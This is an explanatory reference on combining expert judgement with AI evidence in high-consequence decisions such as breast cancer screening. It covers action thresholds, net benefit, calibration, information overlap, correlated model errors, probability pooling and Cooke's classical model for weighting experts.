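# Combining expert judgement with AI evidence in high-consequence decisions

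## Basic concepts: the decision, the expert and the AI

Human–AI decision-making combines two judgements to reach a decision, one by a trained person and one by a computer system that has processed some or all of the same material. Doctors, judges, child-protection workers and military commanders now work this way in cases where an error can deprive someone of life or liberty. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, take the collaboration as given and ask how to structure it so that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Researchers call that result complementarity.

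Suppose a 58-year-old woman with no symptoms has a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist sees nothing worrying and would not call her back before the next screening round in three years. An AI system given the same images marks a small region in the left breast and classifies the mammogram as one that needs further tests. Something like this happened in Aberdeen in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening there found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women, and that the clinic diagnosed 11 more cancers with the support of AI.

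In dealing with such a woman, the clinic faces the four questions this reference covers. The first is how to combine the two estimates. If the radiologist puts the risk of cancer at 1% and the AI puts it at 5%, what is the risk given both? The second is how to present the AI's finding to the people who decide. They could see a score, a marked region or a bare flag, either before or after they have formed their own view. The third is who may overrule whom. British screening sends disagreements to arbitration, a further reading by colleagues. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) found that arbitrators who overruled an AI removed many false alarms but also dismissed some real cancers. The fourth is when to automate, that is, whether the AI could settle some mammograms with nobody looking at them. All four questions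 arise as much for a parole score or an intelligence forecast as for a mammogram.

### What makes a decision high-consequence

A high-consequence decision is one whose errors are severe and hard to reverse. Often the errors are also rare or slow to appear, which makes them hard to learn from. Breast cancer screening has all of these features. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the trial leader Kristina Lång explains that interval cancers, which surface between a normal screen and the next one, are typically more aggressive than others. The time lost before they are found cannot be recovered. They are also rare. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) counted 336 interval cancers among 115,973 women in five British screening services, or about one woman in 345.

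In breast screening, it can take years to learn that a cancer was missed. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening with about 106,000 participants, enrolled its last women in December 2022 and could not report on missed cancers until 2026. Even a later cancer diagnosis does not prove that the earlier reading was wrong. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37. In other fields, decision-makers may never learn whether they were wrong. For example, a parole board that keeps a man in prison does not find out whether he would have reoffended.

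### The action threshold

Accuracy, the share of cases that a decision-maker gets right, is a poor measure for decisions of this kind. Of the women whom Kelly and colleagues followed for 39 months, 1.7% had cancer. A rule that recalled none of them would be right about 98.3% of the women but miss every cancer. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, has a related defect because it does not account for the different consequences of false positives and false negatives. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes this objection.

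The costs come in as follows. Let $p$ be the probability that the woman has cancer, $C_{miss}$ the cost of sending her home if she has it, and $C_{fa}$ the cost of recalling her if she does not (a false alarm), each measured against the right action for that woman. Recalling her has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fa}$. Sending her home has an expected cost of $p\,C_{miss}$. Recall is the cheaper choice when

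$$p > \frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

In the example, the radiologist's estimate of 1% and the AI's estimate of 5% both mean that the woman is probably healthy, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, then at 1% the expected harm is 0.5 from sending her home and 0.99 from recalling her. At 5%, it is 2.5 from sending her home and 0.95 from recalling her. This gap of four percentage points changes the decision, whereas a gap between 40% and 80% would not, because both estimates are above the threshold for recall.

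The formula can also be used to infer, from the risk at which someone would act, how bad they consider one error relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* points out that a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A 5% threshold implies a ratio of 19. Any cut-off in a guideline or in software therefore implies such a ratio, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

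In medicine this reasoning goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of gathering more data, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats above the upper one. A screening recall falls between the two, and a threshold as low as 2% can make sense for it because it leads to more tests and some anxiety rather than straight to surgery.

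A measure called net benefit builds the threshold into the scoring. With $n$ people and a threshold $p_t$, it is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

At 50 to 1, each false alarm counts one fiftieth as much as a cancer found. The table applies this weighting to the rates Kelly and colleagues report for the first human reader and for the AI alone, and includes two trivial rules for comparison.

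| Rule | Cancers flagged (of 2,001) | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.3% | 0 |
| First human reader | about 870 | about 5,500 | 94.3% | 6.6 |
| AI alone | about 1,080 | about 6,500 | 93.6% | 8.2 |
| Recall everybody | 2,001 | 113,972 | 1.7% | −2.4 |

Accuracy ranks the useless rule first and the AI below the human reader, while net benefit reverses both rankings. The AI's lead over the reader does not depend much on the figure of 50. It flagged about 200 more cancers and raised about 1,000 more false alarms, so it comes out ahead whenever a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison is still generous to the AI, because it credits any flag on a woman who later had cancer, and the AI marked the actual lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. A recall for the wrong spot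 might not have found the disease.

### Sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags. In the table, it is 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first reader. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, which is 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the first reader. Both measures depend on what counts as having the condition. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found by screening, the same AI had a sensitivity of 91.3%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% for the AI-supported arm of MASAI and 73.8% for the arm without AI. The 80.5% is not comparable with the British 54.1%, because the British figure also includes cancers found at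 the next screening round.

The likelihood ratio expresses how far a result should move a belief. For a positive result it is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, so the AI's flag has a ratio of 0.541/0.057, or about 9.5. Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. A woman at the average risk of 1.7% starts at odds of about 1 to 57; a flag takes her to about 1 to 6, a probability of 14%. If the AI does not flag her, the ratio is 0.459/0.943, or about 0.49, and her risk falls to roughly 0.8%. Against a threshold of 2%, the flag changes what the clinic should do and its absence does not. (One cannot simply multiply in the radiologist's ratio as well, since the two have looked at the same images.)

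A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Among women to whom a calibrated system assigns 5%, about five in a hundred have cancer. A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. A related problem appeared when Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at two London services in 2023, with a cut-off set on scans from 2016. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still separated cancers from normal scans about as well as before, but a given score no longer picked out the same share of women. Good ranking is therefore not enough for a decision that depends on whether a number is above or below 2%.

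### Clinical and statistical prediction

Experts were being compared with formulas before there were computers. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, traces the comparison to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s helped the Illinois parole board predict which prisoners would reoffend. Burgess took 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work history, scored each 0 or 1 and added them up. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. He also compared his score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 86% of the time for the score, and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time for the score, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also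 answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinical or mechanical methods predict better when both use the same data and there are few possible outcomes. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the clinical method as combining data by informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as combining data by a fixed procedure such as an equation. Meehl concluded that the mechanical method was never worse, and later evidence mostly supports him. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht's account of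 their 136 comparisons, the formula was clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in under 6%.

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way the contest is scored. The cases can be sorted into groups with identical data $x$, where $q_x$ is the share of each group in which the event happens. A judge who sees only $x$ has no grounds for treating two members of a group differently, so the judge makes one prediction per group. The best prediction depends only on $q_x$, and under the Brier score it equals $q_x$. No expert using the same data can therefore beat a table of the correct rates. The proof does not show that any particular formula has the correct rates. Real formulas estimate them from past cases, and the estimates become outdated as the population changes. The claim that ordinary formulas beat ordinary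 experts still depends on the evidence that Grove and colleagues assembled.

An expert can bring data outside $x$. Meehl's example is known as the broken-leg case. A table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. Meehl granted that people notice such facts and that formulas may omit them. But he argued that "always the actuary will have the final word," because we can count how often a clinician is right when he claims that a case is an exception, and ignore him if he still does worse than the table.

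That reply is hard to rebut where exceptions are common enough to count. It is weaker where they are rare and the outcome arrives years later, because the count may then be too small to support a conclusion. Recht raises a different objection, that the person affected by a decision cares about their own case and not about the average. Both sides of the dispute leave room for an expert who has information that the formula lacks. The case is much weaker for an expert who merely reweighs the information the formula already has.

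### Kinds of AI evidence and levels of automation

Burgess's score is the simplest kind of AI evidence. It is a fixed risk score with a short list of inputs that anyone can read and check, so it is easy to see that the list leaves out a fact such as a broken leg.

An image classifier analyses the pixels and produces a score whose basis is much harder to inspect, sometimes with a mark on the suspicious region. People turn the score into a label by choosing a cut-off, which Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, call the operating point. In a Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, labelling the top 3% of scores as positive caught 81.5% of the cancers that screening had found. Labelling the top 10% as positive caught 93% but flagged more than three times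 as many women.

A general language model can write an analysis of a whole case file in ordinary prose. It can use information from letters and notes that a standard form would leave out, so it may well pick up the broken leg. But the analysis may not include a probability, a second run may produce a different text, and there is often no record of how frequently such analyses have been right. The measures in this section apply only after someone gets a definite answer from the model that events can confirm or refute.

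Any of these outputs can have more or less influence on the outcome. In advisory use, the AI gives an output and a person makes the decision, which is how Steyvers and Kumar (2023) define AI-assisted decision-making in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In automated use, the output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes finer distinctions, using a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person.

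They apply the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore rate high at one stage and low at another. In MASAI, the AI's risk score automatically determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but the AI was only advisory in recall decisions, which the radiologists made.

At level 6, advisory and automated use become hard to tell apart. A supervisor who has one minute to veto each output and receives hundreds an hour will leave most of them unopened. Under the definition above, those cases are automated, even if the supervisor is formally responsible for reviewing them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite conflicting evidence, can have a similar effect at lower levels, because a person who approves every output contributes little to the decision.

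## When two judgements are better than one

The value of a second judgement depends on what the first judge already knows. An AI that is right 95% of the time adds nothing if it is wrong about the same women as the radiologist, but a much less accurate AI can be worth having if it catches cancers that the radiologist tends to miss.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this as a formula. They define the value of a piece of information as the amount by which the best possible use of it lowers the expected cost of errors. If $v(H)$ is the value of the expert's information and $v(A,H)$ is the value of the expert's and the AI's together, the AI adds

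$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H)$$

Testing the AI alone measures $v(A)$, not what it adds to the expert's judgement. A new version can score higher on this test and still add nothing in the clinic if it has improved only at detecting what the expert could already see.

Two judgements together can justify a treatment that neither could justify alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, it therefore requires both flags. The calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely.

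### The same two numbers, three answers

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The expert's examination has a likelihood ratio of 6, which brings the odds to 6 to 9 and the probability to 40%. The AI's output also has a likelihood ratio of 6. If $r$ is the share of the AI's evidence, measured on the logarithmic scale, that the expert already has, then

$$\text{odds}=\tfrac{1}{9}\times 6\times 6^{\,1-r}$$

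If the AI drew on a blood test that the expert never saw, $r$ may be close to 0. The odds are then 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. If the AI's result comes from the same X-ray shadow that the expert relied on, $r$ is 1 and the probability stays at 40%. If half of the AI's evidence is redundant, the combined ratio is about 14.7 and the probability is about 62%.

With an action threshold of 50%, the doctor should treat in the first and last cases but not in the second. The doctor cannot tell from the two likelihood ratios which case applies. A doctor who always multiplies them will reach 80% when the right answer is 40%, and six of every ten such patients treated will be healthy. Without the AI, the same doctor would have stayed at 40% and not treated them, so an informative AI can make a decision worse.

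### Information overlap and correlation neglect

The doctor's mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two judgements as independent when they rest on shared evidence. Amin and colleagues model this by treating the evidence in a case as a large pool of small cues, each a noisy reading of the quantity to be estimated. The expert and the AI each see some of the cues. The information overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's cues that the expert also sees.

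The strength of each source is its precision, which grows in proportion to the number of cues it has. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the expert's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. With squared error as the cost, the expert alone has an expected loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ and the AI alone has $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. If $T$ is the sum of the three precisions, an expert who uses the AI but ignores the overlap has an expected loss of

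$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+2\lambda\,\frac{\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here $1/T$ is the loss if the two sources really were independent, and the bracketed term is the factor by which the overlap raises that loss. The table applies these formulas with $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$ and an overlap of 0.67, and also includes the case of an expert who allows correctly for the overlap.

| Precision of the AI | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert with AI, ignoring overlap | Expert with AI, allowing for overlap |
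|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

In the top row, the AI is weak but has some new cues, and an expert who allowed for the overlap would gain from them. An expert who ignores the overlap counts two-thirds of the AI's cues twice, including any errors in them, and does worse than with no AI, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. In the middle row, the AI is strong enough for the new cues to outweigh the double counting. The pair does better than the expert alone, which they call augmentation, and also better than the AI alone, which makes it complementarity. In the bottom row, the AI does better alone than with an expert who ignores the overlap, which they call automation.

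Even a weak AI helps an expert who double-counts if the overlap is below one half. At higher overlaps, the AI helps only once its precision exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$, which is 0.68 in the example. When the overlap is above 0.75 in the same example, the pair is never the best choice, and the decision should pass directly from the expert to the AI once the AI becomes more precise than the expert.

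The paper contains no original data. It bases its claim that people neglect correlation on earlier experiments, including those by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, and leaves measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

### Whether automation wins in the end

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. The last column of the table shows why the second condition matters. In their model, the AI alone does better only when the expert counts the overlap twice. An expert who allows for the overlap always does at least as well as the AI alone, because the expert can add whatever the AI lacks.

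The conclusion also depends on what the AI can find out. Rearranging their formulas shows that the AI alone beats an expert who double-counts only when

$$\frac{\text{expert's cues that the AI also has}}{\text{all the expert's cues}}>\frac12\left(1+\frac{\tau_H}{\tau_0+\tau_A}\right)$$

The right-hand side is always more than one half, so the AI must have more than half of the expert's evidence before it can do better alone. But the model includes cues that the AI cannot get, such as some of what a doctor observes at the bedside. If these make up half or more of the expert's evidence, the AI never does better alone, however many other cues it collects. The proof that automation is inevitable holds the overlap fixed while the AI's precision rises. This assumption eventually fails, because the AI would have to share more cues with the expert than the expert has.

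The claim is therefore plausible for reading mammograms, where the radiologist and the AI look at the same images. It is much weaker for a child-protection worker who has visited the home, although recordings or new sensors could give the AI more of the worker's evidence.

### How different the errors must be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far people and machines make the same mistakes. They distorted each of 1,200 pictures of things such as bears, boats and ovens at four levels and had 145 people and five neural networks sort them into 16 categories. The people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The judgements of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks.

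They then asked when a person and a network together beat both two people and two networks. This is a different test from complementarity as defined earlier, where the comparison is with one expert or one AI. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ measure how well each judge separates the right label from the wrong ones, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judges. If both judges have the same amount of noise, the accuracy of the pair rises with

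$$\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2\rho\,d_1d_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

With correlations like those in the experiment, the formula predicts that the mixed pair does best when the network's $d$ is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the person's and the network's judgements were uncorrelated, the range would widen to about 0.5 to 2.4 times. An AI can therefore be a better partner than a second expert even if it is worse than the expert, as long as it is not much worse.

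The result depends on having a computer program combine the judgements after it has learned, from cases with known answers, how accurate each judge is and how correlated their errors are. Nobody in the experiment saw a network's answer before giving their own. Using each side's confidence scores also improved the program's accuracy. At the heaviest distortion, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time with the full program, but 63.6% of the time when it had neither the confidence scores nor a correction for each side's habitual mistakes.

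*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines which kinds of case the human and the algorithm each handle well. One example has two equally common kinds. The human's average loss is 1.15 on the first and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm's is 0.20 and 0.80. Overall, the human averages 0.75 and the algorithm 0.50. If the final decision gives a weight of three-quarters to whichever is better at that kind of case, the pair averages 0.45 and beats both. If the human's losses are instead 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, their overall averages stay the same, but the pair averages 0.53 with the same weights, which is worse than the algorithm alone. The gain requires each side to be much better than the other on some kind of case.

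Donahue and colleagues' main assumption is that, within each kind of case, the pair's loss lies between the human's and the algorithm's. This excludes the gain in the rare-disease example, where two flags together justified a treatment that neither could justify alone. They also prove that, in their model, whenever the pair achieves complementarity, it does worse than the human alone on at least one kind of case. In the successful example, the loss on the second kind of case rises from 0.35 with the human alone to 0.46 with the pair. If the two kinds of case correspond to two groups of patients, an improved average may be hard to defend to the second group.

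### Why calibration is not enough

The person or program that combines two parties' judgements often has no record of which party tends to be right when they disagree. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows how little anyone can guarantee without such a record. It assumes that both parties are calibrated, that the aim is to be right as often as possible, and that a fixed rule turns their two probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them or following the more confident party. Under these assumptions, any rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must in effect always follow the same party, except when the other gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

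Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 70% probability of being ill, and 70 of them are. An expert gives 200 patients a 10% probability, and 20 of them are ill. Both are perfectly calibrated. Twenty patients are on both lists, and they could all be ill or all be healthy without changing either party's calibration. Whatever a fixed rule prescribes for patients given 70% by the AI and 10% by the expert, it will be wrong about all 20 in one of these cases.

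The theorem allows good collaboration, but only with more information than the two probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make other methods work. One is independence between the judgements, which nobody can ensure when an expert and an AI look at the same case. The other is data on how the two judgements and the outcomes occur together. A hospital can collect such data only if it records the doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the AI's.

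*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses records from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. Under the paper's theory, provided that nobody rejects an answer both parties gave, the pair beats both the clinician and the AI if and only if two conditions hold when they disagree. In cases where the final decision matches the clinician's first answer, the AI must be wrong more often than right. In cases where it matches the AI's answer, the clinician's first answer must be wrong more often than right.

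| Task | Clinician's first answer correct | AI correct | Final decision correct | Clinician kept own answer against the AI: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
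| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

The pair achieved complementarity in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their counts suggest the opposite, because clinicians in those four studies lost far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong AI in 1,019 of 1,188 cases (86%), while those whose first answer was wrong kept it against a correct AI in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%).

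The conditions are little more than a count, made after the event, of who was right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán make a similar point about complementarity in general in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). A doctor cannot use complementarity to decide what to do with the present patient. It is also a relative measure, so a poor clinician and a poor AI can achieve it and still perform badly together.

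### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Records take time to build, and the AI may change before they are complete. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments, but must run the experiments to check the predictions. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Their decision-maker knows how reliable the human estimates are and how they vary with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. They ask when some use of the AI is certain to help in every case consistent with what the decision-maker knows.

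If human and AI errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, it is enough to believe that the AI has at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the requirement is stricter. Let $\delta$ be the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and $\gamma$ the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors. An improvement is certain only if

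$$\gamma<\delta\times(\text{share of the variance in the human estimates that is noise})$$

For an expert whose estimates are one-fifth noise, the shared error must be less than a fifth of $\delta$. The better the expert, the harder it is to be sure the AI will help. The formula assumes normally distributed errors and squared-error loss, though Byun and Wilder extend the result for negatively related errors to other distributions.

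The paper then compares human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On 43 survey experiments in social science, their errors had a correlation of 0.216. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.963, but something in the coding of the data may have inflated both the errors and their correlation. The mean squared error was 0.514 for the humans and 0.451 for the AI, while a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions.

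Byun and Wilder also changed the AI's instructions to try to make its errors more different. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments. There, the AI's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490. The less accurate AI was slightly more useful in combination, which is possible because $v(A\mid H)$ can rise when $v(A)$ falls.

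### Several AI models as one source

A decision-maker who doubts one AI can ask several. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. For an average of $n$ equally accurate estimates with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair of errors, a standard result is that the $n$ estimates are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, about what Steyvers and colleagues found between image classifiers, 15 models are worth 1.4 independent ones, and adding more hardly changes the figure.

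Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In the multiple-choice test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, although giving weaker models the same vote as the strongest must also have contributed. It also infers that the group collectively has the answers, because 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. This inference is weak, since 15 models guessing at random would reach 98.7% on the same measure if each question had four options.

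Rates of shared error are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions, including four that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to three of those four. The first method gives 75% (3 of 4) and the second gives 19% (3 of 16).

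Choosing better models does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. The systems a hospital or court is most likely to buy may therefore be the ones whose agreement provides the least evidence. In the earlier example, a doctor who consulted three models and got a likelihood ratio of 6 from each might multiply the three ratios and raise the probability from 10% to 96%. If the models only repeat one another, the right figure is 40%, the same as after consulting one.

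## Rules for combining independent judgements

An expert who sees an AI's output has to work out how much of it is new information. Alternatively, the expert and the AI can judge the case separately, and a rule fixed in advance can combine their judgements. These judgements are independent only in the sense that neither party has seen the other's answer. Both can still make the same mistake if they rely on overlapping information, and the rules differ in how well they handle this.

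### Two ways to average probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the two probabilities. If the expert's probability is $p_H$, the AI's is $p_A$ and the expert's weight is $w$, it is

$$p_{lin}=w\,p_H+(1-w)\,p_A$$

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$\frac{p_{log}}{1-p_{log}}=\left(\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}\right)^{1-w}$$

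The radiologist puts the woman's risk of cancer at 1%, and the AI's estimate is 5%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 3.0% and the logarithmic pool 2.3%. Both are above the 2% threshold, so the clinic recalls her. If the radiologist had said 0.1% instead, the linear pool would give 2.6% and the logarithmic pool 0.7%, so the clinic would recall her only if it used the linear pool.

Which rule errs depends on why the radiologist is so sure. She may know from an earlier ultrasound that the region the AI marked is a harmless cyst. The linear pool then errs, because the AI's 5% keeps the average at 2.5% or more however good her reason is. But if she is merely overconfident, the logarithmic pool errs, because it lets one extreme number outweigh a moderate one. Under the logarithmic pool, a probability of zero from either party makes the combined probability zero.

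Both pools err when the two parties have different evidence pointing the same way, because neither pool can produce a probability outside the range of its inputs. In the rare-disease example, one flag raised the probability of disease to 6.5% and two independent flags raised it to 83.1%. Either pool would combine two forecasts of 6.5% into 6.5%, which is right only if the second flag repeats the first. Averaging therefore protects against correlation neglect but misses the added support from independent evidence. Even when both forecasters are calibrated, a linear average of their differing forecasts tends to be too close to the overall rate of the event.

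### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which party is better. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, weights each party by its performance on a test. Analysts use it mostly to estimate uncertain quantities, such as the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets.

The analyst first collects seed variables, which are test questions from the same field whose answers the experts do not know. For each question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These three values divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

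The calibration score measures how well they do. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. With $N$ questions, let $s_k$ be the share of true answers that fell in bin $k$ and $p_k$ the share that should have. The analyst computes

$$T=2N\sum_k s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a $T$ at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, the ideal pattern is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006.

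An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this range that the expert's bin $k$ takes up, the score is the average over all questions of

$$\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

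Narrower bins give a higher score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool. The analyst then scores the pool as if it were another expert, and sets the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of the two scores.

If the overconfident expert above has an information score of 2 and the other expert has a score of 1, their weights are about 2% and 98%. Confidence does little to offset poor calibration, which is sensible when the danger lies in extreme outcomes.

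Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, report that equal weights often give a good central estimate, but weights based on experts' performance on test questions express uncertainty better. Performance weighting assumes that performance on the test questions predicts performance on the real ones. They therefore recommend asking both in the same format and, ideally, using test questions whose answers will become known soon afterwards. One of their examples is to ask experts in November 2019 for vaccination figures due in an official report that December.

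An AI can take the same test, and the arithmetic stays the same, but the analyst has to be stricter about the questions. Hanea and Nane warn that briefing documents must not contain the answers, and a language model's training data may include any published answer. A figure published after the model was trained is a much safer test if the model's web access is off.

The test questions should also differ from one another. The chi-squared calculation assumes that they are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One unexpected event can then push many answers into the same bin and make a good expert look bad. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a cut-off meant to reject 5%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three social-science studies carried only as much information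 as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the results for individual experts depended on how he modelled the dependence. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

The choice of accuracy measure matters too. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures to 6,864 estimates from 49 classical-model studies and found that the measures behaved differently.

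In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted the idea to panels made up only of language models. They replaced Cooke's two scores with one, the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. In their main setting, a model that typically assigns the right answer a probability of 80% gets twice the weight of one that typically assigns it 40%. They scored the models on a fifth of the questions in each subject and had the panel answer the rest.

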